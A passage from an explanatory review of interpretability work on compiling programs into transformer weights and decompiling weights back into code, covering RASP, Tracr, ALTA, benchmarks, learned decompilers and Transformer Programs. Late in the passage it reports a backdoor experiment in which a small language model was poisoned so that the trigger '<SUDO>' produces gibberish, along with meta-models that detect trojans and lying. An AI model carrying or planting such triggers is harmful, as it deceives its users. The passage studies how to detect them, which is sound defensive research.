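| Copy a string without repeated symbols | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
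| Copy a string with repeated symbols | no | failed |
| Add two numbers | no | no better than chance |
| Parity | no | no better than chance |

The table is modest evidence by itself. It covers only seven tasks, and Zhou and colleagues already knew that transformers struggle with addition and parity when they decided what RASP-L should forbid.

Their interventions are more persuasive, because they changed a task's program and predicted what would happen. They put the same letter in front of digits that should be added together, so a transformer could find them without arithmetic on positions. They had it write the answer starting from either the last digit or the first. Starting from the last digit gives a much shorter RASP-L program, because each carry depends only on the step before. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most runs that started from the last digit were perfect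 once training went beyond 40 digits, while runs that started from the first digit failed. Training on more varied carries then fixed that failure, as expected from the diversity condition.

Having the model write out intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad, helped on one task and hurt on another. For parity, writing down the running answer turns the forbidden loop into a series of easy steps, and every run trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50. For finding the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad that seems natural to people needs a longer program than the original task, and it made performance worse.

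### A formal version

Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each input length n, the learner picks, from the transformers that give the correct output on every input up to length n/2, one with the lowest or nearly the lowest complexity score. The score includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly distant positions affect one another through position embeddings alone.

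The theorem covers tasks that a single idealised transformer can do at every length, using position information only to look a limited distance away or to follow a repeating pattern. For exactly these tasks, the complexity score stays below some ceiling as n grows and, from some n onwards, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. This is because only finitely many algorithms have a complexity below the ceiling. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the learner can no longer pick it once training covers inputs of that length.

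Every C-RASP program describes a task of this kind, even with the two uses of position added. For any such task, a summary of the first half of the input is enough to compute everything in the second half, and the summary grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying arbitrary strings is not such a task, because the network needs the whole string to copy one with repeats.

Huang and colleagues then trained real transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150. Of 17 regular languages from earlier work, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four. The researchers chose training settings partly by performance on lengths 51 to 100, so the experiment tested whether some setting generalises, which is easier than generalising with a setting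 fixed in advance. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), C-RASP predicts length generalisation much better than older classes of languages do.

The theorem guarantees success once training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't specify that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for C-RASP programs of depth two. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length. But a C-RASP program can be written to accept a string only when its letter counts solve a given set of whole-number equations, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary set of such equations has a solution. So no general method can determine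 whether two decompiled C-RASP programs agree on all inputs.

The result is less discouraging for transformers that also round their numbers inside attention, as real hardware does. These transformers correspond to a smaller fragment of C-RASP. Yang and colleagues proved that, for this fragment, training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are enough, and sometimes necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) adds that, for inputs up to any chosen length, every C-RASP program has an equivalent in this fragment that is at most polynomially larger.

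### A short program exists, but did training find it?

A transformer may be able to represent a program that training never finds. For example, Yang and colleagues note in their B-RASP paper that other researchers have constructed softmax transformers that compute parity, although transformers do not learn it in practice. The problem was milder in the experiments on alternating blocks, where ten-layer transformers scored only 62% on strings of twelve blocks, although weights that solve the task exist.

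*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests why this happens. A large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until one of them begins to improve the model's performance. A task with a short RASP program may therefore still be hard to learn. Huang and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming a learner that fits all its training inputs perfectly and keeps complexity low. It does not cover gradient descent, the method used to train real networks.

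A trained transformer that gives the right answers at every length may still compute them differently from the short program. Zhou and colleagues explicitly do not claim that training produces weights close to those of a compiled RASP-L program, though they found some evidence that their counting network had learned the expected algorithm.

A trained transformer can use a very different algorithm from the RASP program for the same task. In the networks that Weiss and colleagues trained, the attention patterns clearly matched the RASP program on only one of the eight tasks, the histogram with a marker. The reversal network performed the flip as written, but its first layer favoured the last position instead of averaging over all positions to find the length. Sorting differed more, since its RASP program needs two layers but one-layer transformers averaged 99.0% accuracy. They seem to have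 taken advantage of the small alphabet by counting each symbol and working out the sorted string from the counts. A decompiler that returned the two-layer program for such a network would get nearly every output right but describe the wrong algorithm.

Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on sorting and two other tasks, adding a penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. All three reached at least 99% accuracy with patterns similar to the program's, so a transformer can learn these programs when its attention is trained to match them.

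## How does a compiler turn a program into transformer weights?

A RASP program states what each part of a transformer should compute, and a compiler finds weights that compute it. David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built *Tracr*, which does this in six stages. Their main example is `frac_prevs`, a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x:

```
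is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input `xacx`, the answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

### From three lines to 14 numbers

Tracr first turns the program into a graph. The graph starts from `tokens` and `indices`, and each operation adds a node. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

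In the second stage, Tracr lists the values each node can take. These lists are finite because the user has to fix the vocabulary and the maximum input length. On inputs of up to three letters, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr normally uses these lists to store variables in a categorical encoding, which has one slot per possible value, with a 1 in the slot for the current value and 0 in the rest. If the programmer marks a variable as numerical, as with `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, Tracr stores it as a single number instead.

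The third stage translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Element-wise operations become MLPs. The MLP is a lookup table when its inputs and outputs are categorical, and approximates the function with straight-line segments when they are numerical. A `select` and its `aggregate` together become an attention head.

At the letter c in `xacx`, `prevs` selects the first three letters. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and all others 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. Softmax then gives each selected letter almost exactly 1/3 of the attention and the final x almost none. RASP also lets a position select nothing, but softmax always distributes all of the attention. Tracr therefore puts a marker at the start of every input, with a score of 50 after the multiplication. The marker gets nearly all the attention when the head selects nothing else, and almost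 none otherwise.

The fourth stage assigns the parts to layers. `is_x` needs an MLP, and `frac_prevs` needs an attention head that runs after that MLP. Each transformer layer runs attention before its MLP, so the program needs two layers. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing. Tracr uses rules of thumb instead of searching for the smallest arrangement, so some compiled models have more layers than they need.

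The fifth stage gives each variable slots in the residual stream that no other variable uses anywhere in the network. The last stage merges parts that run in parallel and writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, including the letters, the positions, the start marker and a constant 1. The other two hold the program's variables:

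| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention step | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

RASP lets a program join two selectors with "or", but Tracr generally can't compile this. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does. After the multiplication by 100, softmax gives the 1s almost no weight, so the head computes "and" instead. Lindner and colleagues proved that no choice of Q and K fixes this, except in special cases. A programmer can get around it by creating a variable that holds pairs of values, but combining two variables with ten values each takes 100 slots.

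### Compressing a compiled model

To study superposition in a model whose variables they knew, Lindner and colleagues forced compiled models into a smaller residual stream. They added a single matrix W that shrinks every vector written to the stream, and used its transpose to expand the vector again whenever a layer reads it. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only W by gradient descent, to minimise

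error in the final output + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. The second term penalises the compressed model for reaching the right answer by different steps.

`frac_prevs` worked essentially as well with six numbers as with 14, and got worse below six. In a version with eight numbers, the variables that matter most (the input slot for x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. The slots for the letters a, b and c disappeared, since the task does not need them. The position slots, only one of which is active at a time, were stored in superposition. `is_x` partly overlapped with the input slot for x, which carries nearly the same information.

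The result was less reassuring for a program that sorts numbers. For each number, the program counts how many numbers are no larger, uses the count as a target position, and moves the number there. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The difference came from how the two models store the target position. The compiled model uses one slot per possible value, while the compressed model seems to use a single number. Despite the penalty, training had changed how the model represented a variable, so the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly.

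### Loops and what training learns

A Tracr program cannot repeat a step as often as the input requires. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler that can. ALTA gives every layer the same weights, so each additional layer runs the same code. It can also compile to a Universal Transformer, which repeats its layer until a stopping condition holds.

Their parity program stores two variables at each position. `parity` starts as the position's own bit, and `done` starts as true only at the first position. On each pass, attention heads fetch both values from the left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the current position is not, the MLP flips the current `parity` when the neighbour's is 1, and marks the position as done. For the string `101`:

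| | first bit | second bit | third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| after pass 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| after pass 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last value is 0, so the number of ones is even.

ALTA also avoids Tracr's large lookup tables, which need an entry for every combination of input values. It writes the MLP as a list of if-then rules, with one hidden unit per rule, and leaves a variable unchanged if no rule applies. To check whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 words, a lookup table needs 26⁵ (11,881,376) entries, while ALTA needs 1,000 rules. Shaw and colleagues also compiled a program for SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP and gets every example right. *Bridging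 Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) later reduced the number of weights further, for example by storing a yes-or-no variable in one slot instead of two.

Shaw and colleagues then used ALTA to investigate why training often fails to find a program that the architecture can run. They compared three parity programs. Two work through the string bit by bit, one using absolute position numbers and the other using relative positions. The third counts all the ones with a single attention head and looks up whether the count is odd. From each program, they removed every rule and condition that made no difference on training strings of up to 20 bits. They tested what remained on strings of 21 to 40 bits:

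| Program | Longer strings that the pruned version handles |
|---|---|
| Bit by bit, absolute positions | none, because it has no values for the new positions |
| Bit by bit, relative positions | all |
| Count, then look up | those with no more ones than the training strings had |

They also trained networks to imitate each program's variables step by step, and these networks generalised the same way as the pruned programs. A theorem helps explain this. If a program contains rules that the training data never test, some of its compiled weights can change without affecting the training predictions, so the data do not determine their values.

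Transformers trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the counting program. They handled some longer strings, but not strings with more ones than they had seen in training. After pruning, the counting program has 31 rules and the program with relative positions has only seven, but the counting program needs fewer layers, which seems to have mattered more. A decompiler that always chose the program with the fewest rules would have chosen the wrong one here.

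### Compiling into language models

Neither Tracr nor ALTA includes the rescaling step called layer normalisation. Language models use this step, so a compiler that writes into one must handle values whose scale changes from token to token. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) stores a reference number next to each value. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so dividing the rescaled value by the rescaled reference number recovers the original value.

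Sah's compiler widened the residual stream of Granite 4.2 3B, an IBM language model, by 1,140 dimensions and used them for whole-number arithmetic, without any training. Granite then scored 99.17% on 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, with 2,555 extra dimensions, scored 100%. Fine-tuning the same two models on 12,800 examples instead gave 42.2% and 61.7%. These figures come from a single-author preprint.

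Other 2026 projects are more ambitious. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes QwenPU and Qwenputer, which compile a processor into a Qwen model, and qwenFS, which compiles a file system. LM2 itself compiles the calculations of a small trained network into a larger model. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) mentions AlgorithmicLM (2025), which combines several compiled algorithms.

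Some recent work skips the compiler, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote its Breakout network. The method in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) turns explanations into weights without an intermediate language.

### Test cases with known answers

Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods, including decompilers, because the results can be checked against the source program, but writing enough programs takes a lot of work. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. They had hoped language models would write most of them, but GPT-4-turbo, with five attempts per program, got only 57 of 101 right, though it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Most of the programs use between three and ten RASP functions, and the largest compiled models have 2.7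 million weights.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. The contrast also appears in the Breakout networks that Goworek and colleagues studied, which are not transformers. The weights that Astra set had a median size of 10, compared with 0.08 in a network trained by reinforcement learning.

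A method that succeeds on compiled models may therefore still fail on trained ones, which is why Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar. The meaning of a failure on compiled models is less clear. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr models. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, since a method might rely on something that only trained models have. For example, a tool for separating superposed features has nothing to separate in a Tracr model.

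### Training a network to follow a known program

Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test cases more realistic by training new transformers to follow known programs. They matched each head and MLP of the Tracr model to a counterpart in the new transformer, which also had spare heads. They trained the new transformer with interchange interventions, which replace a component's activations on one input with its activations on another.

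For `frac_prevs`, suppose the network is reading `xac`, but the MLP that should compute `is_x` receives its activations from `axx`. Making the same swap in the program changes `is_x` from 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 1, so the answer becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, and training penalises the network for any other answer.

An earlier version of this method never tested the components without a counterpart, so these could perform part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies if swapping the activations of such a component changes the output. A third penalty covers ordinary wrong answers. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

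InterpBench now has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. Circuit-discovery methods also behaved more as they do on trained networks. Earlier tests on a few tasks had found no clear difference between two such methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, but ACDC did clearly better on InterpBench. That comparison may not be entirely fair to subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. The InterpBench models had unusually small gradients, possibly because of how long the models were trained.

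The known answers are also less certain than in a Tracr model. Some spare components affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set their activations to zero instead of swapping them. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Even a correct circuit shows only which head or MLP computes a variable, not how the network stores it. Each model also performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition, so a decompiler could pass every test in InterpBench without having to separate overlapping variables.

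## Can a second network learn to decompile weights?

A compiler such as Tracr can generate unlimited pairs of programs and their compiled weights to use as training data. Several researchers have compiled large numbers of random programs and trained a second network to predict each program from its weights. A network that takes another network's weights as input is called a meta-model.

Tracr follows fixed rules, so someone could reverse it with handwritten code, which would be simpler than training a network to do it. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, considered this but decided against it because such code would work only on Tracr's output. A learned decompiler is worth the effort only if some of what it learns carries over to networks that were trained rather than compiled.

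### Half a million random programs

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, first needed a supply of random programs that actually run. Their generator keeps a pool of variables, which at the start holds only `tokens` and `indices`, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks one of five RASP operations at random, favouring those that are common in hand-written programs.
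2. It fills the operation's inputs with variables of the right type from the pool. If nothing fits, it picks another operation.
3. It adds the result to the pool as a new variable.

Once the pool is large enough, the generator starts removing each variable it uses. Most operations take several inputs and give one output, so the pool shrinks until a single variable remains, which becomes the program's output.

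Thurnherr and Riesen threw out programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or that took minutes to compile. They kept about 533,000, each with 5 to 12 lines.

They wrote each line of a program as four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs, and filled any unused input slots with an empty token. They turned each weight matrix into one token by flattening it into a list of numbers, padding the list to a standard length, and attaching the matrix's shape, layer, head and role (query, key, value, MLP or embedding). The compiled transformers have 8 to 42 matrices, so the decompiler's input is 8 to 42 tokens long.

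The decompiler is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which also translates between two very different kinds of data. A four-layer encoder processes all the weight tokens, and a four-layer decoder writes the program one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the program so far.

### Exact copies and equivalent programs

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, they gave it the correct preceding tokens each time it predicted the next one. In the other, it had to continue from its own earlier output.

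| Share of test programs | Continuing the correct program | Continuing its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's headline figures, over 30% exact reproductions and over 70% equivalent programs, come from different columns. Only the right-hand column resembles real use, because someone decompiling an unknown network doesn't have the correct program to feed in.

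The gap between 26% and 73% exists because many programs compute the same function. In an example from the paper, the original program counts selected positions and then applies `abs(x)`, while the decompiler's version applies `x if x > 0 else 0`. A count is never negative, so the two always agree. Tracr stores such a step as a table of the values that can occur, so both versions probably compile to the same weights, in which case no decompiler could tell which one the programmer had written. Other equivalent programs may take different steps and compile to different weights, so they would produce the right outputs but misdescribe how the network computes them. Recompiling each program and comparing the weights would distinguish these two cases, but Thurnherr and Riesen do not report doing this.

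Perhaps surprisingly, the decompiler wrote more equivalent programs when it continued from its own output than when it was given the correct preceding lines. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest an explanation along these lines. Suppose a program computes two independent variables, A and then B, but the decompiler predicts B for the first line. If it is then given the correct first line, A, it predicts B again, so the resulting program computes B twice and never computes A. If it continues from its own output instead, it writes A next, and the program works as well as the original because the order doesn't matter.

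The 73% should be read with caution, because a decompiler could earn part of that score by guessing common functions. To measure how varied the random programs were, the paper ran 10,000 of them on 1,000 input sequences and counted two programs as the same function if all their outputs matched. About 60% matched at least one other program, although only about 5% had identical code, so random programs evidently often compute the same function. The paper gives no baseline for guessing, and it does not state how many inputs it used to test the decompiler's own programs. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the 26% that matched the original token for token.

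Thurnherr and Riesen also don't claim that the results are readable. They found that a person can need some minutes to work out what a program of only 5 to 12 lines does. Random programs are probably harder to read than most, since nobody wrote them for a purpose.

### A different 73%

Baker's Cambridge master's thesis, from the year before, also reports 73%, but that is the share of individual tokens predicted correctly. The decompiler got whole programs right only 0.3% to 0.4% of the time.

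| | Thurnherr and Riesen | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | about 533,000 | about 900,000 |
| One input token holds | a whole weight matrix | up to 512 weights |
| Decompiler | small encoder-decoder | GPT-2 design with 774 million weights |
| Output | one token at a time | all lines in one pass |
| Whole programs correct | 26% to 30% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

If errors were independent, a decompiler that got 95% of tokens right would get a 50-token program entirely right only 8% of the time. Baker's programs could also be longer, up to 15 lines, and the scoring was harsh. A program's lines can be listed in many orders, so Baker sorted them by their number of steps from the input. If the decompiler missed one line, every later line moved up a place and counted as wrong.

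Element-wise operations, which Tracr turns into MLPs, were the hardest for the decompiler to recover. When a program has several at the same depth, Tracr merges them into one MLP, and the decompiler tended to miss some of them. It also confused logically similar operations. Baker concluded that the decompiler could reliably extract only high-level features of a program.

Baker's supervisor Lauro Langosco and colleagues took up the idea in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024). They used meta-models to generate RASP code, according to Atkinson, and to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Detecting a trojan requires only a yes-or-no answer, so it is a much easier task for a meta-model than writing out the whole program.

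*Meta-Models* (2024) trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language, on tasks such as detecting emotions. The trained model could also detect lying, which was not among its training tasks. This is not decompilation, because the answers are not executable programs.

### Will it work on trained weights?

A decompiler trained on sparse, orderly compiled weights may fail on weights learned through training. This is the main objection to the approach, and Thurnherr and Riesen raise it themselves.

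The order of an MLP's hidden units is another problem. Shuffling them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the MLP computes. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. A compiler always orders the units by the same convention, but training from random weights can end in any of these orders, so a decompiler would have to learn that they are all equivalent.

The programs are different too. A decompiler trained on random RASP programs learns which programs a random generator tends to produce, and there is no reason why training a transformer should favour the same ones. *Tracr* suggests that researchers could build a library of programs representing what they know about the algorithms networks learn. Such a library would be a better source of training pairs, though Lindner and colleagues also think Tracr will probably never compile a full language model.

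A direct test would be to train a transformer in the ordinary way on a task with a known RASP program, then give its weights to a decompiler trained on compiled weights and see what it produces. No such test seems to have been published. Thurnherr and Riesen did not run their decompiler on trained weights, and Baker's slides for *Inverse Tracr* list trying the parameters of BERT, a language model from Google, as a possible next step.

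I expect the decompiler would fail such a test by writing a plausible program that has little to do with the network. The danger is limited because anyone can run the program and compare its outputs with the network's. A learned decompiler does not need to be right every time if it can propose many programs and someone can discard the bad ones.

The usual proposal is to make the training data look more like learned weights. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training their decompiler further on compressed Tracr models, like those Lindner and colleagues made. Baker built one set of compressed Tracr models and a second set of "natural" ones. A natural model starts from random weights, and all of its weights are trained so that each attention and MLP block matches the output of the corresponding block in a compiled model.

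Baker trained a separate decompiler on each set. The decompiler for "natural" models at least has to handle weights produced by gradient descent. But a teacher specified what each layer of those models should compute, which doesn't happen in ordinary transformer training, and Baker acknowledges that they are more constrained than conventional models.

Realistic training data also takes longer to produce. Baker's computer could generate and compile 55 programs a second, whereas every "natural" model needs its own training run. InterpBench has fewer than a hundred models, and a decompiler needs hundreds of thousands to train on. The labels also become less certain. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting program, the model changed how it stored a variable, so a decompiler trained on such pairs would sometimes learn to report steps the network no longer performs.

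Even with perfect training data, the decompiler's size would be a problem. Thurnherr and Riesen's best decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, a network with a billion weights would need a decompiler with a trillion. They suggest narrower tasks, such as decompiling one part of a transformer at a time or looking only for features like backdoors.

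### Language models as decompilers

A general-purpose language model can already program and has probably been trained on a good deal of interpretability research, so it may not need half a million examples. The clearest success so far is the Breakout experiment by Goworek and colleagues, in which two agents turned a network's weights into matching Python. Both agents could use Python to analyse the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and GPT-6 Astra in about four.

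Both models found the same plan. The network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving and four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. Their account matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights, so here the check covers the mechanism as well as the outputs. In another version of the experiment, the two models received no information about the game but still worked out that the input was a 10 × 10 grid and wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs.

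The transfer problem applies to these results too, because a language model had written the network. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes such networks as "programs in network form". It reports rebuilding 21 written transformers for language tasks from another project, in which 99% of the weights were exactly zero and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. It also reports that a single standard step of reinforcement learning destroyed most of the success of one of its own written networks. Written weights therefore seem too fragile to be a good stand-in for trained weights.

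Goworek and colleagues did give Astra some trained networks, but asked it to describe them, not to write code. They trained the networks on three games, two of which they had invented, and gave Astra only the weights and no tools. Astra recovered the board's layout every time. One network had learned to use only six of the nine holes in a game of Whac-A-Mole, and Astra identified exactly those six.

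Astra did much worse on the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by standing on it and doing nothing, but Astra reported that stepping on the mole was enough and that the network avoided the "do nothing" action. In another game, it failed to identify that a spaceship was firing the hazards the player had to dodge. Goworek and colleagues think Astra relied mostly on the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square and a known type of object. A person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap of those weights. A program needs the rules as well as the layout, so Astra's descriptions would not have been enough to write one.

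They also tested trained transformers. Astra received the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each. They had poisoned one of the models so that the keyword `<SUDO>` made it write gibberish. Astra could read the files but not run code. It identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been part of training from the start. When they had added the poison afterwards, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which is not clearly better than guessing.

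Astra never found the keyword or the behaviour. In the 10 successful runs, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in one model and seemingly untouched ones in the other, and it mistook these tokens for the trigger. The difference probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary.

With tools, language models can go further. Goworek and colleagues report that, in the MIT work they were replicating, Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in small character-level language models. This identifies a component and its job, which is closer to a circuit than to a program. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, describes the whole ability as "in its infant phase" and reports that language models still lack the precision to repair a network without damaging other parts.

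## Can a transformer be trained so that it converts directly into code?

Ordinary training can spread a transformer's variables across its activations in any way that works, and a decompiler has to find them. Friedman and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only weights that correspond to a program, and they call the result a Transformer Program. Its operations come from RASP and the layout of its residual stream comes from Tracr, but gradient descent determines what the program does.

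### Named variables, matching rules and lookup tables

In their simplest example, a network with two layers and one attention head per layer reads alternating letters and digits and must output the digit that followed the previous occurrence of the final letter. For `a1b2b2a`, the answer is 1. If the letter hasn't appeared before, the answer is "unknown".

The model's residual stream starts with two variables, the token and the position. As in Tracr, each variable has one slot for each possible value, which here means ten slots. Each of the two heads writes one new variable into its own ten slots, so the final stream holds four variables in 40 numbers, with no overlap between variables.

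Training determines which variables each head uses as its key, query and value, and which key matches each possible query. The head then reads a single position whose key matches. If several positions match, it reads the closest, and if none do, it reads a marker at the start of the input.

After training, the two rules convert to Python. This is part of the result:

```
def predicate_1(q_position, k_position):
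    if q_position in {1, 9}:
        return k_position == 0
    if q_position in {2}:
        return k_position == 1
    # ... one branch for each remaining position

def predicate_2(token, attn_1_output):
    if token in {"a"}:
        return attn_1_output == "a"
    if token in {"b"}:
        return attn_1_output == "b"
    # ... the same for c and d
```

The first head copies the token from the previous position:

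| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied by the first head | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head compares the current letter with these copies. At the final `a`, the only match is the second column, so the head copies the token there, which is 1. This two-step mechanism is called an induction head. The program got every test example right.

The rule for position 9 looks like a mistake, because it copies from position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm, since position 9 is the last and no later position depends on the copy, so nothing in training would have corrected it.

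Harder tasks need two more components, numerical heads and MLPs. Numerical heads can match several positions and add up their values, which lets them count. Each MLP computes a new variable from two existing ones. To convert an MLP to code, Friedman and colleagues run it on every possible pair of input values and store the results in a lookup table. With eight values per variable, the table has 64 entries.

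The last step is a classifier. Each variable raises or lowers the score of each possible answer by an amount called a weight, and the classifier picks the answer with the highest total. The weights are decimal numbers that the Python program loads from a separate table. In slides for a talk, Friedman and colleagues describe the whole model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier. The code shows how the program computes each variable, but a reader has to consult the table of weights to see how the variables produce an answer.

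### Training with soft choices

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but a head either uses a variable or doesn't. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option an adjustable score and let the network use a blend of the options during training. To set the proportions, they add random noise to the scores, divide by a number called the temperature, and apply softmax.

Suppose a head can use either the token, with a score of 1, or the position, with a score of 0. Without the noise, a temperature of 3 gives the token 58% of the blend and the position 42%. At a temperature of 0.1, the token gets more than 99.99%. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, so the blends gradually become definite choices. They then keep the highest-scoring option for each choice and write the result as Python. The Discrete Transformer in *Weights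 to Code* also relies on a falling temperature.

Trying every option instead would be infeasible. Even the first head in the example has 80 billion possible versions, with eight ways to choose its variables and 10 billion possible matching rules for each.

### How well the programs work

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. In the double histogram task, the program has to state, for each item, how many distinct values occur equally often. In frequency ranking, it lists the distinct values from most to least common. In the two bracket tasks, it labels every prefix of a string as balanced, incomplete or invalid. Inputs had up to 16 tokens in the bracket tasks and up to eight in the others. Accuracy in this table is token accuracy, the share of individual output symbols that are correct:

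| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python | Lines after automatic shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sorting | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, and the gap widened on larger versions. With 16 symbols and inputs of up to 16 tokens, the largest gap exceeded 50 percentage points.

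The method also worked on ordinary English, where one task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The Transformer Program had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a method that gives each word its most common label. The program had learned to use context. For example, it was more likely to label a word as a location if the word before it was "at" or "In".

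On four text classification tasks, the Transformer Programs scored within about three percentage points of standard transformers. On three of these tasks, counting words does almost as well, so those results are little evidence of how well the method works. On movie reviews, for example, word counting scored 77.8% and the Transformer Program 77.9%. The program clearly beat word counting only at sorting questions by topic, where it scored 85.6%, compared with 74.8% for word counting and 88.6% for the standard transformer. All of these transformers were tiny compared with a modern language model.

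To find out why larger tasks failed, Friedman and colleagues studied reversal with 16 symbols and inputs of up to 16 tokens. A two-layer Transformer Program can solve this task exactly, but training from random starting values reached only about 24%. They then gave the network parts of the correct solution at the start and let it learn the rest:

| What the network had to find for itself | Accuracy in three runs |
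|---|---|
| Everything | 23%, 24%, 24% |
| Only the contents of the MLP and the classifier | 99.9%, 99.9%, 81% |
| Those, and which variables the MLP uses | 95%, 94%, 95% |
| Those contents, and the first head's variables | 36%, 44%, 42% |
| Those contents, and the second head's variables | 17%, 14%, 20% |

A correct program existed within the allowed weights, and training usually missed it because it could not find the right attention heads.

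### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made three changes to help training find better programs.

The first change is to how choices sharpen, with Lai-Dang and colleagues gradually replacing softmax with sparsemax, which, unlike softmax, can give an option a share of exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives shares of 57%, 35% and 8%, while sparsemax gives 75%, 25% and 0%.

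The second change lets a head blend its matching rule with another attention pattern based on continuous scores. A small network sets the blend according to how uncertain the matching rule seems to be. The third change adds positional information to the values that numerical heads sum.

On frequency ranking, accuracy rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. On sorting questions by topic, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The largest gain in accuracy was on the double histogram, where the new method scored 91.81% and the original method scored 66.78% in the team's own rerun. The new method still scored below the 98.40% that Friedman and colleagues had reported for the original. The rerun used fewer training examples, which may explain part of the gap between its result and theirs.

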